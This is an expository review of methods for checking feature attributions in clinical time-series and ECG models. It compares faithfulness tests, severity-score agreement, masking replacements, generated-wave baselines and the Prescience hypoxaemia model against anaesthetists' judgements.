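### Faithfulness and agreement side by side

The new method, TI-SAE, explains predictions using recurring patterns instead of isolated cells. It is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each of the 1,280 entries is a pattern of up to three signals, active in up to four stretches of time, the "islands" of the title. One pattern combines rising urea and creatinine with falling urine output, which suggests acute kidney injury. A separate selector picks the stretches that best reproduce the prediction, and these determine the attribution of each cell.

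Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They replaced each method's top-ranked readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same signal, and averaged the change in the prediction as they increased the share replaced to half. The table gives this faithfulness score first and the AUROC for agreement with SOFA second, averaged over the three outcomes and both data sets.

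| Method | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 / 0.593 | 0.076 / 0.589 | 0.097 / 0.613 | 0.043 / 0.588 | 0.016 / 0.536 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 / 0.545 | 0.051 / 0.548 | 0.049 / 0.596 | 0.031 / 0.583 | 0.067 / 0.576 |
| WinIT | 0.020 / 0.579 | 0.030 / 0.611 | 0.032 / 0.611 | 0.021 / 0.565 | 0.032 / 0.621 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 / 0.510 | 0.032 / 0.504 | 0.012 / 0.494 | 0.028 / 0.493 | 0.034 / 0.497 |
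| FIT | 0.011 / 0.511 | 0.011 / 0.537 | 0.022 / 0.528 | 0.012 / 0.494 | 0.021 / 0.551 |
| Random scores | 0.002 / 0.502 | 0.003 / 0.502 | 0.002 / 0.502 | 0.006 / 0.502 | 0.007 / 0.502 |

The AUPRC results are similar. TI-SAE ranges from 0.227 to 0.286, WinIT from 0.246 to 0.280, Integrated Gradients from 0.222 to 0.244, FIT from 0.190 to 0.213, and Dynamask from 0.187 to 0.201. Even the highest score is much closer to the random baseline of 0.19 than to a perfect 1.

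Faithfulness and agreement rank the methods similarly on some networks but not on others. Across the nine methods in the study, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.8 for HyMaTE but only 0.3 for STraTS. WinIT had the best agreement on STraTS and on the pretrained discrete network, but on both it was less than half as faithful as the most faithful method.

The most extreme case is Dynamask applied to STraTS's predictions of death in MIMIC-IV. Its faithfulness score was 0.204, more than double that of Integrated Gradients, but its AUROC against SOFA was 0.484, slightly worse than random. Someone who checked only agreement with SOFA would have rejected the method whose selected readings changed the prediction most.

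TI-SAE was the most faithful method on four networks but tied for last on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues traced the poor result to STraTS's design, which averages the input and output of each layer, blurring the differences between cells. When they replaced the averaging step, TI-SAE's AUROC for deaths in MIMIC-III rose from 0.516 to 0.652, while that of Integrated Gradients fell slightly, from 0.622 to 0.608. The original low score was therefore poor evidence that STraTS relied on the wrong readings, since TI-SAE did not suit that network.

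The faithfulness ranking is not secure either. Like Dynamask's local averages, replacing a reading with its neighbour can miss a steady abnormality, which SOFA counts as severe. When the team used each signal's median as the replacement instead, Integrated Gradients beat TI-SAE on four of the five networks. TI-SAE also had an advantage because the team trained its selector to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped, which is close to what the test measures. But this training can't explain all of TI-SAE's lead, since the same selector without the dictionary scored 0.038 on deaths in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.149 for the full method.

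The older methods may have been at a disadvantage too. FIT and WinIT are designed for regular readings, but most cells in these records are empty, so the team dropped the methods' generators and deleted readings instead. Their low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the original methods than they seem. The adapted ExtremalMask did no better than chance, and the team left it out because they doubted their version was reliable.

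### What the four clinicians rated

To make the patterns readable, Yeo and colleagues had a large language model give each one a name, such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). They had the same information as the language model: the pattern's three main signals, its association with death, and records from up to ten example patients.

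The clinicians' mean ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. Weighted kappa, which penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones, was only 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of clinicians. It was low partly because the ratings varied so little, with 94 of the 120 being 4 or 5. A common complaint was that a name such as "Cardiogenic Shock" specified a cause that the signals could not establish.

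These ratings show that the names mostly suit the signals and patients the clinicians saw, but not that the network uses the patterns, which the clinicians had no way of knowing. Any procedure that grouped urea, creatinine and urine output and named the group kidney injury would deserve a good rating, even if the network didn't use that group.

The study's comparisons suggest that the groupings come largely from the data. When the team matched the discrete network's dictionary with those of the other four networks, 78 to 88 per cent of matched patterns shared at least two of their three signals. The networks differed much more in which patterns mattered for the prediction. On a scale where 1 means that one network's ranking perfectly recovers another's top patterns, they scored between 0.09 and 0.16, compared with 0.06 for random matching. The groupings, which the clinicians rated, are therefore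 the part of the explanation that depends least on the network.

The team also designed the dictionary to look sensible by adding a training penalty that discourages patterns that mix organ systems. Removing the penalty lowered the share of patterns with at least two signals from the same organ system from 91.9 to 36.9 per cent, but raised faithfulness from 0.149 to 0.184. Clinicians would probably have preferred the dictionary trained with the penalty, even though it was less faithful.

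Removing patterns from the network's reconstructed activations is a more relevant test of whether the network uses them than rating their names. Removing the 26 patterns that the selector ranked highest shifted the predicted risk of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random from the selected patterns. The ranking evidently contains some information about the network, which ratings of names could not have shown.

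In a second exercise, a language model turned the output of TI-SAE and of Integrated Gradients into short written explanations for 50 patients. The same clinicians judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts, and their majority vote favoured TI-SAE in 39 cases and Integrated Gradients in four, with seven ties. The names seem to have produced much of this preference. With the names removed, a second language model acting as judge split 24 to 23 between the two methods. When the first language model could group Integrated Gradients' cells into concepts before writing, the judge preferred the resulting explanations to TI-SAE's by 39 to 11.

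The clinicians also rated "faithfulness" in this exercise, but only as whether the text matched the method's output. A text can match that output perfectly even when the attribution misrepresents the network. By majority vote, 42 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons were ties.

### A baseline that ignores the model

The main objection to using SOFA as a reference is that good agreement with it doesn't require a model. A program that applied the SOFA limits to the record and marked every severe reading would have an AUROC and AUPRC of 1, far above any method in the study. In the toy example, it would score higher than the correct Shapley values.

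That program already contains the answers, so a fairer baseline would rank readings by how many standard deviations they lie from the signal's median, without using SOFA or the network. It might not do very well, because it would also pick out extreme lactates and heart rates, which are labelled not severe in the reference. An even simpler baseline would always rank signals in the same order, with those most often severe at the top. Yeo and colleagues ran neither baseline. Their only control was random scores, and beating those shows only that a method tends to favour abnormal readings.

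The evidence on this objection is mixed. A baseline that ignored the network would get the same score for every network and outcome on the same patients. TI-SAE's AUROC ranged from 0.312 to 0.756, so its attributions clearly depend on the network or on the selector trained for it. WinIT's AUROC stayed between 0.552 and 0.657 across all 30 combinations of network, outcome and data set. It averaged 0.61 for death and 0.59 for readmission, although severity should matter less for readmission and the networks predicted readmission poorly. WinIT would produce roughly this pattern if it mainly followed abnormal values, or if all the networks relied on similar readings. The missing baseline would help to distinguish between these explanations.

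The baseline should go through the deletion test as well. If it matched WinIT on agreement but deleting the readings it picked barely changed the predictions, we could learn little about the networks from WinIT's agreement. If it did well on both, the networks probably do respond to abnormal values, and it would be unclear what the attribution methods add to a chart with the abnormal readings in red.

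A faithful attribution can also disagree with SOFA for a good reason. About 86 per cent of the patients survived, and a network may predict survival because blood pressure and blood acidity are normal. TI-SAE's dictionary for deaths in MIMIC-III contains 162 patterns significantly associated with survival, including one for stable blood pressure. Such readings count as unimportant under the severity reference. Agreement with SOFA is therefore not necessary for clinical plausibility in low-risk patients, although Yeo and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

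This may explain TI-SAE's AUROC of 0.312, which came from the discrete network's predictions of long stays in MIMIC-IV. A value that far below 0.5 means the method usually ranked severe readings below the others. Yet its faithfulness score was 0.032, compared with 0.012 for WinIT, which had the best agreement. Scoring patients with high and low predicted risk separately would show whether normal readings account for the mismatch.

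The same baseline would be useful for tests that involve no severity score. *GARLIC* keeps the half of each record that its attributions rank highest, retrains the network on that half, and measures its accuracy. On one set of intensive-care records, the AUROC for predicting death was 0.864 with the full records, 0.856 with the top half, 0.747 with a random half and 0.711 with the bottom half. Retraining avoids feeding the network unrealistic inputs, but it shows where the useful information is in the records, not what the original network used. Keeping the most abnormal half might work nearly as well, and comparing the top half with a random half doesn't test this.

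### Skin coverage in camera-based pulse measurement

Anatomy can provide a more direct reference than a severity score. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) studies a network that estimates the pulse from video of a face, using the faint changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. Chen and Nordling trained a separate copy for each of eight recording conditions, which differed in lighting and in whether people sat still, spoke, turned their heads or cycled.

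They measured agreement by *skin coverage*, the share of an attribution that falls on the skin of the face and nose. A separate program outlined the skin, so the outline contains no information about the pulse network, but it would still score a perfect 1 as an attribution.

Chen and Nordling therefore tested faithfulness separately. They sorted the positions in each frame into eight groups, from highest to lowest attribution, and masked one group at a time throughout the clip. They then compared every pair of groups. A pair raises the faithfulness score if masking the higher-ranked group changes the estimated pulse wave at least as much as masking the lower-ranked one, and lowers it otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in attribution get more weight, and the score ranges from −1 to 1.

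The best of the four methods, Beyond Intuition, combines attention with gradients. It had a median skin coverage of 0.789 and a median faithfulness of 0.837 for people sitting still in moderate light. On a public data set recorded under similar conditions, the figures were 0.826 and 0.917. These results are much better than any in the intensive-care study, but the task is also easier to check because the pulse signal has to come from skin.

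They also had the true heart rate for every clip, and found that a good attribution did not mean a good estimate. They calculated 252 correlations between the two attribution scores and three measures of accuracy, each within one person and one recording condition. Of these, 186 were between −0.10 and 0.10, and 28 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. A network can rely on the right areas of skin and still get the pulse wrong, for instance because the person is moving. Similarly, an alarm model can rely on the right blood pressure readings and still give a false alarm.

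In dim light of about 40 lux, Beyond Intuition's median skin coverage fell to 0.180 and its median faithfulness to −0.178. The negative faithfulness means that masking the higher-ranked areas tended to change the output less than masking the lower-ranked ones. Attributions this unfaithful don't show which areas the network used, so the method needs checking before anyone concludes from the low skin coverage that the network had started using the background.

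## What to put in place of a masked stretch of ECG

The choice of replacement values can decide which attribution method ranks higher, as it did for TI-SAE and Integrated Gradients on the MIMIC records. Researchers can't avoid this choice, because an ECG network takes a fixed number of readings and anything that fills a gap is itself a reading. Even zero isn't neutral, because it means the electrodes detected no voltage, which a network can learn to associate with a stopped heart or a loose wire.

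### Five replacements for one QRS complex

Suppose a toy detector for premature ventricular beats scores each QRS complex at 0.4 times its peak in millivolts. One complex peaks at 2.0 mV, so its score is 0.80. The trace is at 0.1 mV just before the complex and 0.3 mV just after it, and the whole recording averages 0.2 mV. An earlier normal beat from the same patient peaked at 1.2 mV. A generator trained on many people's normal beats produces complexes that peak at 1.0 mV on average.

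| Replacement for the complex | Peak after masking (mV) | Score after masking | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The recording's mean | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| A straight line across the gap | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| The patient's earlier normal beat | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Generated normal complexes | 1.0 on average | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The largest attribution is two and a half times the smallest, for the same detector and heartbeat. Replacing the stretch with zero, the mean or the straight line removes the spike, so these attributions compare this beat with no beat. Using the earlier beat or the generated complexes compares it with a normal beat, which is closer to what a cardiologist does. But if the beat under test had also peaked at 1.2 mV, replacing it with the earlier beat would have given an attribution of 0, even though the detector depends entirely on the peak.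 With this kind of replacement, an attribution of 0 can mean that the reading was normal, not that the model didn't use it.

Zero and the mean also create sudden jumps at the edges of the gap. Huang and colleagues object to both because these jumps can affect the model's output. They use *linear interpolation*, which draws a straight line between the readings at the two edges:

Bₜ = X_start + (t − t_start) / (t_end − t_start) × (X_end − X_start)

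Here Bₜ is the replacement value at time t, and X_start and X_end are the real readings at the edges. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) do the same in *CoLaX*, a newer method also tested on ECGs. Interpolation removes the jumps, but the training data is still unlikely to include a heartbeat with a straight line where the spike should be. Masking frequencies instead of time steps doesn't solve the problem, because setting frequency components to zero can also introduce artefacts, as Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) note in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*.

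Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, argue for using the person's own resting ECG as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, because cardiologists judge changes against it. The resting ECG must line up with the recording being explained, since a spike opposite a flat stretch produces a large attribution unrelated to the heart's condition. They therefore slide the resting ECG along by up to one heartbeat, multiply the two recordings point by point at each shift, and keep the shift for which the sum of the products has the largest absolute value.

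Their network estimated physical exertion from the ECG, and the P and T waves received the highest attributions. The baseline may have contributed to this result. Integrated Gradients assigns low attributions to readings close to the baseline, so with a resting ECG as the baseline, a QRS complex that hardly changes with exercise gets a low attribution, however tall it is.

A masked beat can be replaced with an earlier normal beat from the same patient, but in intensive care there may be none on record. A long-standing abnormality would also appear in both beats, so the swap would not show its effect on the score. When an earlier normal beat is available, it can help separate the effect of shape from that of timing. Replacing a premature complex with a normal one leaves the beat early, so a large drop in the score suggests that the model relied on the complex's shape. If the score hardly changes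 after this swap but falls when a flat line replaces the beat, the model more likely relied on timing.

### Flat lines and asystole

Getnet and colleagues say that no physiological condition makes every ECG reading zero, but asystole, in which no QRS complex appears for four seconds or more, comes close. At 60 beats a minute, flattening three consecutive complexes creates such a pause, and a deletion test that masks much of the strip can easily do this.

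Suppose an alarm model scores the danger of any abnormal rhythm, and gives 0.95 to a strip with five seconds of ventricular tachycardia. Flattening those five seconds removes the tachycardia but leaves a pause long enough to count as asystole. If the model scores the result at 0.93, the tachycardia gets an attribution of only 0.02, even though it set off the alarm. In an alarm for genuine asystole, the evidence is already a flat line, so replacing it with zeros changes almost nothing, and the most important stretch gets an attribution near 0. Filling the pause with the patient's earlier heartbeats would show its importance.

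*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem outside medicine. Baer and colleagues trained two kinds of network on four public data sets and explained 300 examples per class with five attribution methods. They masked up to half of each series and calculated a degradation score, as Suh and colleagues did for heartbeats. The scores were often good for some classes and poor for others, and the replacements with the best overall scores often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest that a network learns to associate certain values with a class, so filling in those values can strengthen the prediction it was supposed to weaken.

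Averaging the scores for true and false alarms hides this. A method that scores 1 on true alarms and 0 on false ones averages 0.5, which looks respectable. Baer and colleagues subtract half the difference between the two classes' scores, which lowers the result to 0. Reporting the two scores separately would be simpler and would also show which kind of alarm the test fails on.

Other models have the opposite problem, because their training data contain no flat lines. *NeuroECG* (2026) describes a system that uses bedside ECGs to predict neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. It cuts the recordings into ten-second segments and discards any with very little variation, assuming that an electrode has come off or the trace is only noise. A heavily masked segment would resemble the discarded ones, so the model's output could change simply because the input is unrealistic.

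### Independent and conditional replacement

A replacement can be realistic by itself but inconsistent with the rest of the record. *Independent replacement* draws a value for the masked signal without using the remaining signals, while *conditional replacement* draws one that fits them. The literature often calls these "interventional" and "observational", respectively.

The choice affects Shapley values, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write as

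φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here M is the number of signals, R is an order in which to restore them, and S_R is the set restored before signal i. The function v(S) is the model's average score when the signals in S have their real values and the others have replacement values. The sum covers all M! orders.

A patient's heart rate is 120 beats a minute according to both the ECG and the light sensor on the finger. A toy model calculates its score as 0.01 × (ECG rate − 80) and does not use the finger sensor, so this patient's score is 0.40. Across all patients, the two rates have the same mean of 80, the same spread, and a correlation of 0.9. If only the finger rate is known, the best linear estimate of the ECG rate is 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 116, which gives a score of 0.36.

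| Signals with real values | v, independent replacement | v, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| ECG rate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Finger rate | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With independent replacement, the ECG rate gets 0.40 and the finger rate gets 0, which matches how the model works. With conditional replacement, the finger rate adds 0.36 if restored first and nothing if restored second, so its Shapley value is 0.18. The ECG rate gets the remaining 0.22. A clinician who had marked the finger signal as important would then seem to agree partly with a model that never uses that signal.

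Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so it received no credit under independent replacement, but it received some under conditional replacement because it is correlated with the inputs. FIT, one of the methods for intensive-care records described earlier, could likewise credit a reading the model does not use, because its generator draws the missing readings to fit the one being scored.

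Researchers disagree about which kind of replacement is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature should mean independent replacement, and that it is a mistake to make SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, more conditional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite view from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that independent replacement tests the model on combinations of values that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large attributions. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives an example with two correlated features, where many of the test points fall well outside the training data and the model has to extrapolate.

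In the toy example, independent replacement could pair an ECG rate of 120 with a finger rate of 75. Such pairs are rare but can occur, for instance when a sensor slips, and a more complicated model might respond to the mismatch itself. Conditional replacement avoids these pairs, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it requires a separate model of how the signals are related. Errors in that model would affect the attributions.

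Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent and conditional replacement should depend on the question, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's most important features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by independent replacement. In the second, they simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40, because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had left out. For an alarm, independent replacement is therefore the better way to find out whether the model is at fault, while conditional replacement is more useful for finding out which signals contain information about the patient.

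### Generated waves in GRAIL

*GRAIL*, an October 2026 paper by Enver Menadjiev and colleagues, describes a method that tries to make independent replacement realistic. It masks whole parts of a heartbeat and works as follows:

1. It divides the beat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the background between them, using boundaries that cardiologists have marked.
2. It describes each region by a few named features, such as its level, slope and peak height.
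3. To mask a region, it draws new feature values from a reference group, by default normal beats. It then generates a random curve with those features that joins the trace smoothly at both ends.
4. It repeats this with many combinations of features and gives each feature an *Owen value*.

An Owen value is a Shapley value computed using only the orders that keep the features of each region next to each other. Suppose the features are QRS height, QRS width and T-wave height. Of their six possible orders, the Owen value leaves out the two in which T-wave height comes between QRS height and QRS width, and averages over the other four. The values for QRS height and QRS width therefore add up to the Shapley value that the whole QRS complex would have as a single unit.

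Menadjiev and colleagues also tried conditional replacement, which they expected to change the results on real ECGs, but the totals for each region stayed the same to about 15 decimal places. In their method, a masked feature can be conditioned only on other features of its own region, and a region's total depends only on combinations in which the whole region is present or absent. Conditional replacement can therefore change how credit is divided within the QRS complex, but not the complex's total.

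This also limits how realistic the masked beats can be. A generated QRS complex matches the trace at its edges but does not otherwise depend on the T wave that follows it. Premature ventricular beats often have a T wave that points the opposite way from the QRS complex. Giving such a beat a normal QRS complex while keeping its T wave would create a combination that few real hearts produce.

### Scores with realistic and unrealistic replacement

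Menadjiev and colleagues tested the method on six data sets. The main ECG set has 4,000 single beats from two public databases and five yes-or-no tasks, and they generated explanations for 100 of the beats. Another set, LUDB, has 1,799 examples, and the task is to tell whether the left ventricle is thickened. They generated explanations for 20 of these examples, 30 from each of two simulated sets, and 24 from each of two industrial sets.

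The faithfulness score is a rank correlation that is high when removing the regions with the highest attributions changes the model's output most. The table gives the score for masked stretches replaced with generated waves ("realistic") and with a neutral filler ("unrealistic"). For WindowSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for windows of time, the table shows the better-scoring of its two versions. C-SHAP calculates Shapley values for properties of the whole series, such as its trend.

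| Method | ECG, realistic | ECG, unrealistic | LUDB, realistic | LUDB, unrealistic | Simulated, realistic | Simulated, unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.657 | 0.535 | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| WindowSHAP | 0.646 | 0.517 | 0.463 | 0.574 | −0.268 | 0.553 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.462 | 0.611 | −0.227 | 0.491 |
| C-SHAP | 0.659 | 0.402 | 0.437 | 0.295 | −0.397 | 0.484 |
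| Dynamask | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.208 | 0.128 | −0.114 | 0.083 |

On the main ECG set, GRAIL beats WindowSHAP by 0.182 with realistic replacement and loses to it by 0.143 with unrealistic replacement. The same switch shrinks GRAIL's lead over Dynamask from 0.212 to a negligible 0.008 and drops GRAIL from first to ninth of the 13 methods compared.

This contradicts the claim, in the paper's summary of its results, that GRAIL "still wins on real data" when it uses its rivals' kind of replacement. The detailed comparison that follows covers only two rivals, C-SHAP and GS-SHAP. GRAIL scores 0.028 below C-SHAP and 0.039 above GS-SHAP, and Menadjiev and colleagues treat both differences as insignificant. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that GRAIL "almost reaches" the performance of other methods. Even this overstates GRAIL's performance, since it scores 0.374 and WindowSHAP scores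 0.517.

GRAIL also has an advantage in the realistic test, because the test replaces regions with the same kind of generated wave that GRAIL used to calculate its attributions. Menadjiev and colleagues describe rival methods' good scores with unrealistic replacement as teaching to the test, but the same objection applies equally to GRAIL. A fairer test would use a replacement that none of the methods had used, such as real QRS complexes from the same patient's normal beats.

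The method also depends heavily on the cardiologists' boundaries. A version that finds its own regions scored 0.496 on the main ECG set with realistic replacement. Ten of the 12 rivals scored higher, but the rivals were still using the regions the cardiologists had marked.

One of the paper's results helps determine what is at fault when an attribution and a label disagree. In a separate test on 40 LUDB examples, the researchers included the patient's age and sex in the attribution alongside the ECG regions. Cardiologists look mainly at the QRS complex for a thickened left ventricle, but age received more credit than any part of the ECG in 62.5 per cent of cases. Adding age and sex reduced the share of cases in which the expected region ranked first from 57.5 to 32.5 per cent, while faithfulness barely changed (from 0.598 to 0.597).

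They then checked the importance of age without using Shapley values. Changing only the age to a typical value shifted the model's output by an average of 1.149 in log-odds, which changes the odds by a factor of about three. The agreement was therefore lower because the model really does rely on age, which a label covering only the trace could not include. The criteria for this diagnosis vary with age, so whether the model should rely on it this heavily is a medical question.

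### Errors from the generator

A generator's errors can be mistaken for properties of the alarm model. Suppose a patient's QRS complexes have always peaked at only 0.4 mV. The toy detector would score a normal beat from this patient at 0.16. Replacing the beat's complex with generated ones that average 1.0 mV would raise the score to 0.40, so the complex would get an attribution of −0.24 because it differs from other people's. Replacing it with the complex from an earlier beat of the same patient would give the correct attribution of 0.

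Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether their generator's range of predictions was realistic. If it were, 10 per cent of real readings would fall below the generator's tenth percentile, 20 per cent below its twentieth, and so on. The largest gap between the expected and actual shares was 23 percentage points on ECGs and about 39 on simulated data. They acknowledge that a high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of a good generator.

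They also tried three generators on 40 simulated examples. The default generator scored 0.662 with realistic replacement and −0.092 with unrealistic replacement. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, scored 0.610 and 0.335, and a diffusion model scored 0.430 and 0.439, though with much less computation. The alarm model and the data were the same each time, so anyone who uses generated replacements should repeat the analysis with a second generator, or with real beats, before concluding that the alarm model caused a surprising attribution.

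### Retraining after removal

An older way to handle unrealistic inputs is to retrain the model on masked data, so that masked examples are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"). The researcher masks the cells that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test example, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its accuracy. If its accuracy is much lower than the original model's, the masked cells must have contained useful information that the rest of the input could not replace.

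The procedure takes a lot of computation. The original paper repeated the training five times for each method and each level of masking. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three repeats, or 120 training runs, and had to leave out ImageNet, a large collection of images, because it would have taken too much computation.

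A more fundamental drawback is that ROAR tests a series of retrained models instead of the original one, as *GANMEX* (2020) notes. *GARLIC*'s retraining test shares this drawback. In the example with two heart rates, a faithful attribution shows that the model uses only the ECG rate. If a researcher masks that rate and retrains, the new model can learn to use the finger rate instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct attribution gets a poor score. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is removed. This is a serious limitation for ECGs, because one heartbeat appears in up to twelve leads.

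The new model can also infer the answer from the shape of the gaps. If an attribution method masks exactly the QRS complex, a wide gap shows that the complex was wide.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, which may favour methods with broad, smooth maps. In the 2019 comparison, Grad-CAM was among the best methods and Integrated Gradients did poorly. Suh and colleagues found much the same when they measured overlap with labelled heartbeats. Blurred maps could have helped Grad-CAM in both cases, so its good ROAR score does not independently confirm that its maps are faithful.

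Some researchers train a single substitute model that can handle masked inputs, as in TimeX, which Frehr and colleagues describe. This takes much less computation than ROAR, but the explanation is only as good as the match between the substitute and the original. Another option, which Baer and colleagues mention, is to include masked examples when training the original model. The test then uses the model that raises the alarms, which has now been trained on such gaps. A hospital that has bought a finished alarm system can't do this, so it has to compare several replacements for the masked stretch.

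## Anaesthetists' risk factors compared with a hypoxaemia model's

Prescience is an alarm model that warns anaesthetists during surgery that a patient's blood oxygen may soon fall too low. Doctors associate this condition, *hypoxaemia*, with cardiac arrest, delirium and slow-healing wounds. The model's feature attributions are Shapley values with independent replacement. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described Prescience in a 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, and compared the factors it relied on with those that anaesthetists consider important. They measured the anaesthetists' judgement by asking them and by training another model to imitate them, and the two methods gave different results.

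### How Prescience works

Lundberg and colleagues used minute-by-minute records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between May 2012 and June 2014. They defined hypoxaemia as an oxygen saturation (SpO2) of 92 per cent or lower on the pulse oximeter, a light sensor usually worn on the finger. Before surgery, their *initial* model estimates the risk of hypoxaemia at any time during the operation. Their *real-time* model continually updates its estimate of the risk for the next five minutes. They trained the initial model on 42,420 procedures and the real-time model on about 8.1 million time points.

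Both models are gradient boosting machines, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees need a fixed set of inputs, so the team summarised each signal with running averages and variances that give recent readings more weight. With drug doses, laboratory results, patient details and words from the notes added, the real-time model had 3,905 inputs.

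Each explanation groups all of a signal's summaries together and gives the signal one Shapley value, so it can show that SpO2 raised the risk but not which minute of SpO2 did. To mask a signal, the software substitutes values from 20 typical records. The attributions add up in log-odds, so their effects on the odds multiply. In one example, a high body mass index (BMI) multiplied the patient's odds of hypoxaemia by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the gas in each breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, which makes the odds about 2.4 times the usual ones.

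The team checked the explanations against simple occlusion, which replaced one signal at a time with random values from other records and averaged the results. The two methods agreed closely, with an R² of 0.92 for end-tidal carbon dioxide (the level at the end of a breath out) and 0.81 for inspired oxygen (the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in). This is good evidence that the approximations in the Shapley calculation caused little error. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because both methods used independent replacement. The team also showed results only for these two signals, not for SpO2.

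### What the anaesthetists listed

Before anyone used Prescience, four anaesthetists listed the factors they consider most important when judging the risk of hypoxaemia. *Stated importance* is the importance that clinicians report in this way. The table gives the top five factors from each anaesthetist's list for the next five minutes of surgery, and from the single list the team made by merging them.

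| Rank | Anaesthetist 1 | Anaesthetist 2 | Anaesthetist 3 | Anaesthetist 4 | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgical procedure | Falling SpO2 | Tidal volume | SpO2 trend | SpO2 |
| 2 | BMI | Falling tidal volume | Breathing rate | Surgical interventions | Tidal volume |
| 3 | Inspired oxygen | Rising peak airway pressure | SpO2 | High airway pressure | Peak airway pressure |
| 4 | Tidal volume | Rising carbon dioxide | End-tidal carbon dioxide | Events such as a collapsed lung | End-tidal carbon dioxide |
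| 5 | Recent anaesthetic drugs | Rising heart rate | Peak airway pressure | Patient's position | BMI |

No factor appears on all four lists. SpO2 tops the merged list, but anaesthetist 1 did not mention it. Merging removed the type of surgery, which three of the four anaesthetists had mentioned in some form, and several of anaesthetist 4's entries, such as a kinked breathing tube.

Lundberg and colleagues compared the merged list with each input's share of Prescience's accuracy, averaged over many procedures. They concluded that the two rankings correspond well but gave no statistic. Comparing ranked lists can't show whether the explanation for a single warning was right.

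### The imitation model

Five anaesthetists also took a prediction test on a website that replayed stored surgical data. They estimated the risk of hypoxaemia for 198 operations about to begin and for 523 moments during surgery. They had Prescience's help with about half the cases, so each case received two or three unassisted estimates. All five were co-authors of the paper, and the survey answers came from the same group.

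The team trained a new gradient boosting model to predict the anaesthetists' unassisted estimates from the recorded data. Each input's importance to this *imitation model* is taken as its *inferred importance* to the anaesthetists. This is a clever approach, because people can't always say what influenced them. It also measures importance on the same scale for the anaesthetists and Prescience.

However, 198 and 523 examples are very few for fitting a model with thousands of possible inputs. Prescience's real-time model was trained on more than 15,000 times as many. Even with 42,000 procedures, gradient boosting predicted hypoxaemia only slightly better than a simple linear model. The team refitted the imitation model 20 times on random resamples to see how much the importances varied, but resampling can't add cases the test never included. If no breathing tube kinked in the 523 moments, every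 refit would give kinked tubes an importance of zero.

A useful control would be to train the same kind of model on Prescience's predictions for the 523 moments and see whether it recovered Prescience's known reliance on each input. If it did not, its results for the anaesthetists would deserve little trust.

### Why stated and inferred importance differ

The two measures can differ even if the anaesthetists understand their own reasoning perfectly. One reason is that a list of important factors may include rare emergencies, whereas an average depends on how often each factor occurs. Suppose a dangerously high airway pressure adds 3 points to an anaesthetist's estimate of risk but occurs in 2% of cases, while a slight dip in SpO2 adds 0.5 points and occurs in 40%. Averaged over all cases, airway pressure contributes 0.06 points and SpO2 contributes 0.20. The anaesthetist would be right to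 list airway pressure first, but an accurate imitation model would still rank SpO2 higher.

The anaesthetists may also use different evidence in the test than they do at work. They had only plots and notes in the test, whereas in the operating theatre they can see that the surgeon is pressing on a lung or that the patient is lying head down. The imitation model therefore describes how they judge a replayed record.

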